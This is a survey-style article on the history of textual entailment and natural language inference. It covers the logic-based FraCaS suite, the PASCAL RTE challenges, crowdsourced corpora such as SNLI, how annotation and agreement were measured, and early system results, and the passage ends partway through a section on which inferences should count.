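# Recognizing textual entailment, from the PASCAL challenges to crowdsourced natural language inference: how the task was defined, labelled and changed

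## The task and the terms needed to follow it

Recognizing textual entailment is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. A person or a program reads a short text, called the premise, takes it as true, and decides whether a second sentence, called the hypothesis, follows from it. Many applications need this skill. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that is asked whether John bought a book and has a document containing "John bought a novel yesterday." The program can use the document only if it recognizes that buying a novel is buying a book. Other uses listed in the paper include search, summarization and machine translation.

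Most current datasets sort pairs of sentences into three classes. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the classes to their workers with a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field," and three sentences to set beside it:

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
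| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

If two dogs are running through a field, there are animals outdoors, so the first hypothesis follows. The dogs might be puppies and might be chasing a stick, but neither follows from the caption. They can't be on a couch, assuming both sentences describe the same dogs at the same moment.

An annotator who labels a finished pair reads the premise and the hypothesis and picks a label. The workers who built the corpus were given the premise and a label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit. A system takes the two sentences and returns a label, and its accuracy is the share of pairs on which its label matches the one in the dataset. Some datasets have only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so the hypotheses about the stick and the couch would both be labelled non-entailment. Entailment can hold in one direction only. "Two dogs are running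 through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the second sentence does not entail the first.

The task has two names. "Recognizing textual entailment" (RTE) comes from a series of yearly challenges, RTE-1 to RTE-7, that PASCAL, a European research network, launched in 2005. "Natural language inference" (NLI) is now the usual name. In *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, Poliak (2020) finds that researchers use the two interchangeably and objects to both. Poliak argues that "NLI" could cover almost anything that involves drawing a conclusion from language, including question answering, and that "entailment" has a technical meaning in linguistics that is stricter than what the datasets test. Poliak would instead call the task "Recognizing Textual Inference."

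### Logical entailment and everyday inference

In the strict sense, a premise logically entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation, however far-fetched, in which the premise is true. In the same strict sense, the label is contradiction if the hypothesis is false in all of those situations, and neutral if it is true in some and false in others.

Readers accept inferences that do not follow logically. Almost any reader would infer "There are Algerians in France" from "There are Algerians in Paris," but Korman and colleagues point out that this is not a logical entailment, because Paris could come to be part of another country. The reader relies on knowing that Paris is in France, which the premise does not state.

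Everyday inference therefore allows some conclusions that logic does not, but it also excludes some that logic allows. A text that says Oswego both is and is not the capital of New York logically entails every sentence, including "El Paso is the capital of Texas," because there is no situation in which the text is true. A set of axioms likewise entails every theorem that mathematicians could derive from it, even the ones nobody has derived yet. No ordinary reader draws such conclusions. People who build a dataset have to decide which of the two relations they want.

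Textual entailment is based on everyday inference. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (2011) says that a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This standard depends on what readers would infer, and it allows conclusions that could turn out to be false. Further information can also undo an entailment, a property that logicians call nonmonotonicity. For example, a reader infers from "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" that some passengers died, but drops that inference if the text continues, "In fact, they all did." A logical entailment survives any addition to the premise, because additions can only narrow the set of situations in which the conclusion must hold.

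The inference about the crash is an implicature, a term the philosopher H. P. Grice introduced for what a speaker conveys without saying it. Implicatures are of two kinds, and both cause problems for annotators.

A conversational implicature arises from the assumption that the speaker is being cooperative. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do, because a speaker who knew that all of them smoked would normally have said so. The sentence could still be true if all athletes smoked, and the speaker can cancel the implicature by adding "Indeed, all do." *Implicature*, the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts this with conventional implicature, which comes from the meaning of the words. In its example, "The queen is English and therefore brave," the word "therefore" commits the speaker to the idea that bravery follows from being English.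 The speaker hasn't stated that idea, but can't assert the sentence and then take the commitment back. "Again," "stop" and "know" also have this effect, and people often call the extra content a presupposition.

Annotators can disagree about whether the premise "Some athletes smoke" contradicts the hypothesis "All athletes smoke." An annotator who considers every situation the premise allows will answer neutral, because the premise is compatible with every athlete smoking but doesn't imply it. Another, who reads "some" in its everyday sense, will infer that some athletes don't smoke and answer contradiction. Both are competent and apply a consistent rule, so unless the instructions specify which rule to use, the label depends on who labels the pair.

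### FraCaS, the logicians' test

The first well-known set of such problems took a firmly logical approach. It came from FraCaS ("A Framework for Computational Semantics"), a project that joined groups in Amsterdam, Edinburgh, Saarbrücken, Stuttgart and Cambridge working in formal semantics, the study of meaning with the tools of logic. Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) presented the project's test suite in *Using the Framework*. They held that drawing inferences is central to understanding language, and that inference problems were therefore the best way to test how well a program handles meaning. The problems are in plain English, so the test favours no particular logical notation.

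Linguists wrote the problems by hand and arranged them by phenomenon under nine headings, including quantifiers, plurals, tense and verbs of belief. Each problem has one or more premises, a question, and usually an answer in brackets. In one problem, the premise is "Some delegates finished the survey on time," the question is "Did some delegates finish the survey?" and the answer is "Yes." In another, the premise is "No delegate finished the report on time" and the question is "Did no delegate finish the report?" The answer is "Don't know," because a delegate may have finished it late. Both questions drop "on time," but the conclusion follows only in the problem with "some," so a program that merely compares vocabulary is unlikely to get both right.

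Unless a problem indicates otherwise, its premises are the only information a solver may use. For example, when the writers ask whether at least a few committee members are from Scandinavia, given that a few are from Sweden, they add a premise stating that all people from Sweden are from Scandinavia. By the same rule, the example about Algerians in Paris would need a second premise stating that Paris is in France.

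MacCartney later put the suite into machine-readable form. *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set* lists 346 problems, 192 of them with a single premise. Of the 346, the answer is yes in 180, "don't know" in 94 and no in 31. MacCartney also turned the questions into statements, and in that form yes, no and "don't know" correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral.

That leaves 41 problems outside the scheme, with answers such as "Yes, on one reading." In one problem, the premise is "Few great tenors are poor" and the question is whether there are great tenors who are poor. The answer in the suite is "Not many," and MacCartney coded it as undefined. Even specialists who wrote their own sentences and allowed no outside knowledge produced some problems that could not be given a single label.

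Cooper and colleagues included conclusions that do not follow because a program could otherwise pass by always answering yes. They also saw that "don't know" is the hardest answer for a logic-based system to justify. Failing to find a proof does not show that none exists, and no general procedure can always determine whether one does.

FraCaS was far too small to train a learning system on, and was never meant for that. Its central idea reappeared in 2003, when Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues, in *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding*, proposed detecting entailment and contradiction as a minimum test for any program that is supposed to understand text. They called this a necessary condition, but not a sufficient one. For example, anyone who understands "No civilians were killed in the Najaf suicide bombing" and "Two civilians died in the Najaf suicide bombing" can see that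 they conflict. The researchers also saw that some entailments need outside knowledge. A gardener who doesn't know that belladonna and deadly nightshade are the same plant won't realize that an order to uproot one is an order to uproot the other. They thought this was arguably a gap in the gardener's knowledge of botany, not a failure to understand the language.

### From several judgments to one gold label

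The linguists who built FraCaS could supply the answers themselves. When the standard is what a typical reader would infer, someone has to ask readers, and they disagree. A gold label is the single label treated as correct for a pair in a dataset after readers have answered.

One way to choose a gold label is to keep only the pairs on which people agree. For RTE-1, a second judge labelled each pair without seeing the first judge's answer, and the organizers discarded the pairs on which the two differed. Another way is to vote. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for about a tenth of their pairs, including the one the hypothesis writer intended, and made any label with at least three votes the gold label. About 2 percent of these pairs had no majority, and they left those out of their experiments.

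A gold label chosen by vote doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed. For example, the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" was paired with the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella." The person who wrote the hypothesis intended it to be neutral. Two of the other four annotators agreed, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The gold label is neutral, as it would have been if all five had agreed.

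The percentage of pairs on which annotators chose the same label is a simple measure of agreement across a dataset, but it can mislead badly when one label is much more common than the rest. Artstein describes a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 belong to the rare category annotators are looking for. If two annotators each marked 200 items and had none in common, they would still agree on about 98 percent of the text.

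Kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement that annotators reached with the agreement they would have reached by guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and kappa is the fraction of that maximum the annotators achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Artstein's two annotators score very slightly below 0.

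The two labels in RTE-1, true and false, were about equally common. Two judges who each answer "true" half the time at random will both say "true" on a quarter of the pairs and both say "false" on another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. The real judges agreed on roughly 80 percent of the pairs, which gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, the organizers, report this figure in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) and call it moderate agreement. The figure includes the disputed pairs, which the organizers later discarded.

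Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, who need not be the same people for every item. Observed agreement is the proportion of pairs of annotators who gave an item the same label, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each label occurs overall. Bowman and colleagues report an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.70 for their validated sentence pairs, with 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

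The crowd workers' kappa of 0.70 and the RTE-1 judges' kappa of 0.6 both correspond to a raw agreement of about 80 percent. The crowd workers' kappa is higher because they chose among three labels, which lowers chance agreement to a third if the labels are equally common. Kappa does not measure whether the labels are correct. Annotators who share a misreading of the instructions will score well, and a low score could come from carelessness or from sentences with two defensible readings.

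### From 346 problems to half a million pairs

The datasets that matter most for the history of the task came in this order:

| Year | Dataset or development | Size | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | FraCaS | 346 problems | yes, no, don't know, and some others |
| 2005 | RTE-1 | 1,367 pairs | true, false |
| 2014 | SICK, built partly by automatic means | 4,500 training pairs | three labels |
| 2015 | SNLI, the corpus of Bowman and colleagues | 570,152 pairs | three labels |
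| 2018 | MultiNLI, its successor with more varied texts | hundreds of thousands of pairs | three labels |
| from 2019 | Studies of disagreement between annotators | varies | often many judgments per pair |

In under twenty years, the size of the largest of these collections grew more than a thousandfold. Semanticists supplied the answers at first, followed by small teams of annotators and then by thousands of people doing paid piecework online. The wording of the instructions gives only mixed evidence that the definition of entailment loosened over this period. PASCAL's annotators were to accept a hypothesis that was very probable, even if not certain. Ten years later, the SNLI workers had to write one that was "definitely" true, which on its face is a stricter demand, though their instructions were far shorter.

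## How the PASCAL challenges defined and tested entailment, 2005 to 2011

FraCaS tested whether a program could follow the logic of English sentences. The PASCAL challenges grew out of a more practical complaint, that researchers working on question answering, search, summarization and translation were each dealing separately with the many ways people can state the same fact. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, who organized RTE-1, argued in the PASCAL proceedings that this made methods hard to compare, because each group measured only how much its own application improved. Researchers in one area could also miss useful work in another. Parsing, by contrast, had its own tests and research community.

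They proposed that all these needs depend on recognizing a single relation between two pieces of text. Suppose someone asks a question-answering system what Peugeot manufactures, and it finds a report that Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory. It can turn the question into the statement "Peugeot manufactures cars" and check whether the report entails it. An information extraction system, which fills in tables of facts such as who killed whom, has to recognize the many sentences that express the same fact. A search engine should return documents that entail the statement behind a query. A summarizer can drop a sentence that the rest of the summary already entails. A correct machine translation should mean the same as a human translation, so each should entail the other. If one relation covers all these tasks, researchers can build one entailment "engine" and use it for each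 of them.

The organizers did not try to connect their entailment relation to the literature on logical entailment, which they considered beyond the scope of the challenge. They expected most of the difficulty to come from vocabulary and sentence structure, and much less from what they called "relatively delicate logical issues."

### A definition in terms of probability

Two of the organizers had already worked on a more exact definition. Dagan and Glickman (2004) proposed the idea in a workshop paper, *Probabilistic textual entailment*, and Glickman and Dagan (2005) set out the mathematics in *A Probabilistic Setting and Lexical Cooccurrence Model for Textual Entailment*. In their example, a system is checking whether John speaks French and finds the sentence "John was born in France." The sentence doesn't prove that he speaks French, but it makes it much more likely.

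To make this precise, they imagine a source that produces texts. Along with each text, the source produces a hidden possible world, which is an assignment of true or false to every hypothesis. Let $Tr_h = 1$ be the event that the hypothesis $h$ is true in that world. Then a text $t$ probabilistically entails $h$ if

$$P(Tr_h = 1 \mid t) > P(Tr_h = 1)$$

In words, the hypothesis is more likely to be true once the source has produced the text than it was beforehand.

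This condition is very weak on its own. A report that a woman bought a lottery ticket raises the probability that she won the jackpot, but a system should not conclude from it that she won. Glickman and Dagan therefore use the inequality only to decide whether there is any entailment. They treat the probability on the left as a measure of confidence and say that applications would typically need it to be high, but they do not specify a threshold.

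The definition has some consequences that are not obvious from the everyday wording. No text can entail a hypothesis that was already certain, because nothing can raise a probability of 1. This excludes tautologies, even though every text logically entails them. The definition also takes into account that the source chose to produce the text. Most people whose fathers were born in Italy were born there too, so the fact that a man's father was born in Italy would make "He was born in Italy" likely. But writers mostly mention a father's Italian birth when the child was born somewhere else, so someone who reads the sentence about the father should conclude that the man was probably not born in Italy. Glickman and Dagan found support for this when they entered that sentence in a search engine. A definition based only on the truth of the text would miss such inferences from what a writer chooses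 to mention, which resemble Grice's conversational implicatures.

Glickman and Dagan also chose not to separate knowledge of language from knowledge of the world. Inferring that someone killed a person from the fact that they murdered them requires knowing what the words mean, while inferring that someone lives in France because they live in Paris requires knowing geography. Applications need both kinds of knowledge, and the researchers saw no clear boundary between them.

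### How annotators made the pairs for RTE-1

The RTE-1 organizers defined a text as entailing a hypothesis if people, interpreting the text in the typical way, can infer the meaning of the hypothesis from it. They called this definition "somewhat informal" and said that it assumes a common understanding of language and common background knowledge. They also called it operational, meaning that it corresponds to the criteria they gave the annotators, who did not estimate probabilities. The annotation guidelines are therefore as much a part of the definition as its wording.

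Annotators collected pairs in seven settings, each modelled on an application:

| Setting | Text | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Information retrieval | a passage that a search engine returned for the hypothesis | a statement based on a prominent sentence in the news |
| Comparable documents | a sentence from a news article | a sentence with similar wording from another article on the same story |
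| Reading comprehension | a passage from a news story | a statement suitable for a high school comprehension test |
| Question answering | a passage that an online system offered as an answer | the question as a statement, with the answer filled in |
| Information extraction | a news sentence that may express a relation, such as killing | a plain statement of that relation |
| Machine translation | a human or an automatic translation | the other translation of the same passage |
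| Paraphrase acquisition | a news sentence | the sentence reworded with a paraphrase that a program suggested |

In the question-answering setting, an annotator might start from the question "Who is Ariel Sharon?" and the passage "Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon, visited Prague." The annotator picks a candidate answer from the passage and uses it to turn the question into the hypothesis "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister." The pair is true. In the information extraction setting, an annotator looking for killings of civilians might find the sentence "Guerrillas killed a peasant in the city of Flores" and write the hypothesis "Guerrillas killed a civilian." This pair is also true, but only if the reader assumes that a peasant is a civilian, which a FraCaS writer would have had to add as a second premise.

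The guidelines settled some questions that the definition leaves open. Annotators ignored tense because the text and the hypothesis might come from documents written at different times. For example, one text gives the Beatles' pay for evening and lunchtime sessions at the Cavern Club, and annotators accepted the present-tense hypothesis "The Beatles perform at Cavern Club at lunchtime."

A pair was labelled true only if every part of the hypothesis followed from the text, but the inference could be very probable rather than certain. According to one text, a shootout in May 1993 at Guadalajara's airport killed seven people, among them Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo. The hypothesis was that the cardinal died in 1993. The organizers labelled the pair true, though they noted that he could in theory have been badly wounded in the shooting and died in 1994. Linguists soon objected to the reasoning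 behind some of the other labels.

The organizers also told annotators to avoid vague examples, in which the hypothesis might be true but is not clearly very likely. In Glickman and Dagan's terms, this instruction removes the middle of the probability scale and keeps hypotheses that are either close to certain or clearly unsupported. Their sentence about John's birth in France, which they used to explain why entailment needs probabilities, is arguably the kind of example the annotators were supposed to leave out.

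Finally, annotators replaced pronouns and similar expressions with the names they stood for, so each pair made sense by itself, and they often shortened the sentences. They tried to vary the difficulty of the pairs without including too many hard ones.

### How the organizers filtered the pairs, and whether outsiders agreed

The person who created each pair judged it first. A second judge saw only the two sentences, without the article or question behind them. The organizers discarded the roughly 20 percent of pairs on which the two disagreed. One organizer then reviewed the rest and removed pairs that seemed controversial, about another 13 percent of the original number. This left 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, so the annotators must have created about 2,040.

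The organisers wanted labels that other research groups would accept, and three groups checked some of them. Bos and Markert, at Edinburgh and Leeds, labelled all 800 test pairs and matched the official label on 95 percent. Vanderwende, Coughlin and Dolan of Microsoft Research reached 96 percent agreement on about a third of the test set. Bayer and four colleagues at MITRE, an American research corporation, reached 91 percent on a sample of the development set.

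The 95 percent figure is the most useful of these because it covers a whole test set. MITRE's figure comes from one judge, who differed from the official label on six of 70 pairs. With so few pairs, the gap between 91 and 95 percent could easily be chance. Microsoft's figure covers 295 pairs that its annotators judged they could settle from sentence structure alone, which were probably among the clearest in the set.

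Even there, 11 labels differed. In one pair, the text describes something made from the dust of four of Jupiter's tiniest moons, and the hypothesis is "Jupiter has four moons." The Microsoft annotators answered true because anything with more than four moons has four. The official label is false, which fits the everyday reading that Jupiter has only four. In another pair, the text says that a man sobs as he is charged with killing his three-year-old son, and the hypothesis says that he killed him. The official label is true. Vanderwende and colleagues answered false and wrote in the PASCAL proceedings that this pair and seven others should be removed from the dataset because the judgment needs knowledge that neither sentence supplies. A charge doesn't establish guilt, so it's hard to see how this label passed two judges and a review. Still, Vanderwende and colleagues concluded from the overall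 agreement that the task was well defined.

Bayer and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The organizers had already removed every pair on which their own judges disagreed, and in that light they found 91 percent "somewhat troubling." They doubted, for example, that someone "in bloody clothes" is thereby "covered in blood." They were also unsure how much knowledge of the world a reader may bring. One pair requires a step from a domestic threat to a threat of attack, which is more convincing to a reader who thinks of al-Qaeda and September 11, both of which the text mentions. And they argued that few of the true pairs involve much inference. Two researchers went through 140 of them and classed 131 as mere paraphrases, like the step from "John murdered Bill" to "Bill was killed by John." Only the remaining nine resembled the step from the murder to "Bill is dead." (The example is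 a loose one, since not every killing is a murder.)

MITRE had also built its own collection from newspaper headlines and the opening paragraphs of their articles. Nobody had removed the disputed cases from this collection, and the judges agreed on only 81 percent of cases even after a trial round and extra guidelines. Some disagreements came from messy data, but others seemed impossible to resolve. For example, one article reports that Shanghai's Hongqiao Airport has "performed safe operation" for some 2,600 consecutive days, and its headline says the airport operates smoothly. One judge thought safe operation entailed smooth operation and another did not, and Bayer and colleagues could not imagine a guideline that would settle the disagreement.

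That 81 percent is close to the 80 percent that the RTE-1 judges reached before filtering. The two collections differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the similarity suggests that agreement on the published pairs was high mostly because the organizers had removed the pairs that people disagreed about. The remaining pairs are a fair test of programs, since a low score cannot be blamed on arbitrary labels, but they are much weaker evidence of how far people agree on everyday inferences.

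### How well the first systems did

Sixteen groups submitted the output of their programs. Half of the test pairs were true, so a program that always gave the same answer would score 50 percent. With 800 pairs, a score above 53.5 percent is better than chance at the 5 percent significance level. Most systems scored between 50 and 60 percent. Rada Mihalcea, who did not take part, reached 56.8 percent with a program based only on how many words the two sentences share. Only two submitted runs that covered the whole test set scored higher, both at 58.6 percent.

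Neither of those runs used any grammar or logic. MITRE's combined measures of how similar two strings of words are, including some from machine translation. The other was Glickman and Dagan's. They treated a hypothesis as true if each of its words is "true," and estimated the probability of each word from the single word in the text that best predicts it:

$$P(Tr_h = 1 \mid t) = \prod_{u \in h} \, \max_{v \in t} \, \frac{n_{u,v}}{n_v}$$

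Here $u$ is a word in the hypothesis, $v$ is a word in the text, $n_v$ is the number of documents that contain $v$, and $n_{u,v}$ is the number that contain both words. For RTE-1 the counts came from a web search engine. A text with "murder" can support a hypothesis with "kill" because documents that contain "murder" often also contain "kill."

A method like this can't tell who did what to whom. One text in the test set mentions that Latvia defeated Turkey in a playoff. The annotators paired it with a true hypothesis, "Turkey is defeated by Latvia," and a false one, "Latvia is defeated by Turkey." Both contain the same words, so the formula gives them the same probability.

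More ambitious systems did no better. Five groups used logical provers. MITRE's other system translated sentences into a logical notation and searched for a proof. It processed 587 of the 800 pairs, found a proof for only 21, and was right about 11 of those. The system had hardly any background knowledge, so it answered "false" to almost everything.

Scores also depended heavily on the setting. The best accuracy on comparable documents, where both sentences come from reports of the same event, was 87 percent. The organizers observed that some systems scored above chance overall only because of this setting.

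Vanderwende and colleagues estimated how much better a program could do in principle. For each of the 800 test pairs, two linguists judged whether a perfect parser, a program that identifies the grammatical structure of a sentence, would be enough to decide whether the text entailed the hypothesis. They judged that it would be enough for 37 percent of the pairs, and for 49 percent if the program also had a general thesaurus. A typical example is a text that begins "The Alameda Central, west of the Zocalo," with the hypothesis "The Alameda Central is west of the Zocalo." About a quarter of the pairs required turning a descriptive phrase into a full sentence in this way.

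A program that classified 49 percent of the pairs correctly and guessed at random on the rest would score about 74 percent, well above any system in RTE-1. This suggests that the early systems could have improved a lot by handling grammar better, even without difficult reasoning. But the estimate is generous. The two linguists initially agreed on only 72 percent of the pairs, and many of their "false" answers depended on noticing that the two sentences have no structure in common, which they weren't sure a program could detect reliably. In one such pair, the text is about an ambulance crew that finds a kidnapped baby, and the second sentence is "A baby girl bought an ambulance at a Melbourne shopping mall."

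The organizers acknowledged that the even split between true and false pairs was artificial, and they did not claim that the mix of easy and hard pairs matched any real application. A score on RTE-1 therefore could not predict how well a system would do in one. They had also asked annotators to make sure that shared words did not give away the answer, and in hindsight the annotators had overcorrected. Among pairs with very high word overlap, more were false than true. Three groups noticed this pattern, which affected the design or performance of their systems. MITRE's translation model, trained on headlines, could tell whether an opening paragraph entailed its headline about 80 percent of the time, but it was barely better than chance on the RTE-1 development pairs. Bayer and colleagues attributed this to the false pairs in RTE-1, whose sentences shared a great deal of content by design.

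### What changed from RTE-2 to RTE-7

The first five challenges kept the same basic exercise, and the last two replaced it with a search through documents:

| Edition | Size | Agreement (kappa) | Teams | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-1 (2005) | 1,367 pairs | about 80% (0.6) | 17 | 58.6% on the full test set |
| RTE-2 (2006) | 1,600 pairs | 89.2% (0.78) | 23 | 75% |
| RTE-3 (2007) | 1,600 pairs | 87.8% (0.75) | 26 | 80% |
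| RTE-4 (2008) | 1,000 pairs | – | 26 | 74.6% |
| RTE-5 (2009) | 1,200 pairs | – | 21 | 73.5% |
| RTE-6 (2010) | search in documents | – | 18 | F-measure of about 48 |
| RTE-7 (2011) | 43,846 candidate sentences | 0.98, after corrections | 13 | F-measure of 48.0 |

The scores for RTE-4 and RTE-5 are for the two-label version of the task. From RTE-4 on, teams could also choose a version that separated hypotheses the text contradicts from those it neither entails nor contradicts.

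RTE-2 added the words "most likely true" to the definition, and Bar-Haim (2005), in *The Second PASCAL RTE Challenge*, used them in the call for participation. The change made little practical difference, although the new wording sounds looser than that of RTE-1, because RTE-1 annotators were already accepting very probable inferences under their guidelines.

The organizers of RTE-2 also wanted more realistic examples, so they took most of them from the output of real systems. They reduced the seven settings to four: question answering, information retrieval, information extraction and summarization. The systems' mistakes supplied false pairs that nobody had to invent. One published example pairs a text about the use of Arabic "from the Eastern Mediterranean to the Philippines" with the hypothesis "Arabic is the primary language of the Philippines," a mistake that a question-answering system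 could well make.

Annotation also became more thorough. At least two people from different institutions, and usually three, judged each pair in RTE-2. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) reports that three people judged every pair in RTE-3. Agreement was clearly higher than in RTE-1, but the organizers still discarded many pairs. In RTE-2 they removed about 44 percent of the candidate test pairs, 18 percent for disagreement and the rest because they seemed controversial, too difficult or redundant. In RTE-3 they removed 19 percent for disagreement and then 9 percent of what remained, or about 27 percent in all.

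Giampiccolo and colleagues also report that most disagreements between annotators arose when the hypothesis was more specific than the text. It might contain an extra detail, or state as fact something that the text gave only as someone's opinion. In these cases, one annotator applies the rule that every part of the hypothesis must follow from the text, while another accepts the hypothesis as close enough.

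The RTE-3 guidelines also explicitly covered the use of background knowledge. Annotators were to assume, for example, that a country's capital is in that country and that a state's prime minister is a citizen of that state.

The best result of the series was 80 percent, by Hickl and Bensley in RTE-3, eight points ahead of the next system. They used a large corpus of entailment examples, and Giampiccolo and colleagues cite their system when they say that large resources remained crucial to performance. But the RTE-3 data may also have been easier. *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, compares the first five challenges by the share of words in each hypothesis that also appear in its text. In RTE-3 it was 71 percent for true pairs and 54 percent for false ones, a wider gap than in either earlier challenge, so a program could tell them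 apart more easily by counting shared words. One such program, which used only word classes and measures of string similarity, reached 61 percent.

After RTE-3 the scores fell, though the datasets differ too much for an exact comparison. The American standards institute NIST joined the organizers, and the challenge became part of its Text Analysis Conference. The texts also grew longer, from an average of about 25 words in the RTE-1 development set to about 40 in RTE-4, and some RTE-3 texts ran to a paragraph. RTE-5 had texts of up to 100 words, which the organizers left unedited, including typing errors. Systems now had to work out what "he" or "the company" referred to, whereas the RTE-1 annotators had replaced such references with names.

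According to Bentivogli and colleagues, an expert annotator could create and label only about six pairs an hour, or judge about forty existing ones. For RTE-5, the organizers discarded about 25 percent of the pairs for disagreement and another 20 percent as unsuitable, so the annotators must have created nearly 2,200 pairs to end up with 1,200. At six pairs an hour, that takes more than 360 hours, not counting second judgments. A collection the size of SNLI would have taken about 95,000 hours at the same rate.

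### Entailment in whole documents

By this time the organizers also worried that the test pairs were unrealistic. NIST's *Textual Entailment Search Pilot Task Guidelines* (2009) describe the pairs in the earlier challenges as "artificially adapted," say that these pairs helped researchers get to know the task, and announce a trial on real data. In this trial, part of RTE-5, a system received a hypothesis and a set of documents and had to find every sentence that entailed the hypothesis. *The Sixth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Bentivogli, 2010) reports that this search became the main task a year later, replacing the isolated pairs.

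RTE-7 repeated the exercise with few changes. The setting was summarization, in which a program has to recognize that several sentences convey the same information. The organizers broke sentences from automatic summaries of news stories into simple statements, which served as hypotheses. A sentence about Martha Stewart's upcoming release from prison and makeover on a magazine cover produced four hypotheses, including "Martha Stewart seems to have undergone a makeover." The organizers took other hypotheses directly from the news articles. For each hypothesis, a search engine retrieved up to 100 candidate sentences from ten articles on the topic, and three people judged every candidate.

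Annotators and systems now had to read each sentence in context. For example, one candidate sentence reports an allegation that "the Texan" had used the blood booster EPO during a Tour win in 1999. It counts as entailing the hypothesis "Lance Armstrong is a Tour de France winner" because the rest of the article shows who the Texan is and which Tour is meant. RTE-1 annotators had ignored tense, but RTE-7 annotators had to interpret the tense of each sentence relative to the day its article was published. Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues had met these difficulties when they prepared the trial for RTE-5. In *Considering discourse references in textual entailment annotation*, they discuss references to people and things, to places and times, and to events.

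*The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* also limits the use of background knowledge. A reader may combine the text with what they already know, but "knowledge alone cannot entail H." Many readers in 2011 knew that Armstrong had won the Tour, but a sentence that mentioned only his age still would not have entailed the hypothesis, because it would have contributed nothing. Similarly, under Glickman and Dagan's inequality, a text that leaves the probability of a hypothesis unchanged does not entail it.

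Real documents also did away with the artificial balance of the earlier data. In the RTE-7 test set, only 1,308 of 22,426 judgments were positive, just under 6 percent. A system that always answered no would be right 94 percent of the time, so the organizers stopped using accuracy. They used the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of the sentences a system selects that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct sentences that it finds):

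$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

After seven years of challenges, the best system had a precision of 47 percent, meaning that more than half of the sentences it selected were wrong, and a recall of 49 percent. Its F-measure was 48.0, compared with 37.4 for simply selecting the top five results from a standard keyword search. The task was harder than in the early challenges, but it was also closer to the use the organizers had originally intended for entailment systems.

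The kappas of 0.98 in RTE-7 and 0.6 in RTE-1 are not directly comparable. The organizers calculated the RTE-7 figure after a round of correcting annotators' mistakes, while the RTE-1 figure compares two annotators' initial judgments. Most of the RTE-7 candidates were also easy to reject, and agreement was 95 percent where at least one annotator had answered yes.

Two other tasks tested whether entailment systems could help with real applications. In one, a system had to decide whether a statement was new, given a set of earlier articles. The best F-measure was 91, compared with 78 for calling everything new. In the other, a system checked facts that other programs had extracted from documents, such as Simon Cowell's age. The best F-measure was 19, compared with 12 for accepting everything. Only two teams took part in this second task, and the organizers suspected that most systems could not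 handle the test set of almost 24,000 cases.

RTE-7 was the last of the yearly challenges. Its organizers did not announce or explain the end, and they wrote about continuing to show that entailment systems are useful in real applications. But interest had been falling, with the number of teams dropping from 26 in RTE-4 to 21, 18 and finally 13. The best result in the main task had not improved between RTE-6 and RTE-7, although the average had. The move to whole documents probably contributed to the decline, because it made taking part much more work than in RTE-1, where a newcomer needed only a program that could compare two sentences.

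## The dispute over which inferences should count

The RTE-1 organizers wrote that their task definition was "clearly not mature yet," and the program of the PASCAL workshop in April 2005 included a panel on what counts as textual entailment. Two months later, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch of the Palo Alto Research Center published a critique of the definition, *Local Textual Inference* (2005). They praised the challenge as an attempt to test whether programs understand language, separately from whether they know facts about the world. But they thought some of the labels were wrong and the organizers had not made clear which inferences come from language.

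The organizers had not promised to separate knowledge of words from knowledge of the world. Their definition assumes common background knowledge, and two of them, Glickman and Dagan, had already declined to make that separation. Part of the dispute therefore comes from different ideas of what the challenge was for. A search engine benefits from any knowledge that leads it to the right document, but a researcher who wants to know whether a program understands the word "all" needs test items that the program won't pass or fail for some other reason.

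### What an author is committed to

Zaenen and colleagues start from what the author of a text is committed to. An author who writes "The earth is flat" is wrong, but readers can tell that the author presents it as true. The researchers therefore assume that the author is trustworthy and ask what else a reader may conclude from the text. They distinguish three kinds of inference that depend on language, and add a small stock of shared knowledge.

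Entailments follow from what the author asserts. "Bill murdered John" entails "Bill killed John," because murder is a kind of killing. Negation reverses the direction, so "Bill didn't kill John" entails "Bill didn't murder John." Words like "all" have similar effects. If all companies have to file annual reports, then all Fortune 500 companies have to, but it doesn't follow that all companies have to file them with the SEC, the American financial regulator. Both conclusions add words to the premise, but only the first follows, so a program can't detect entailment just by checking whether one sentence contains the other's words.

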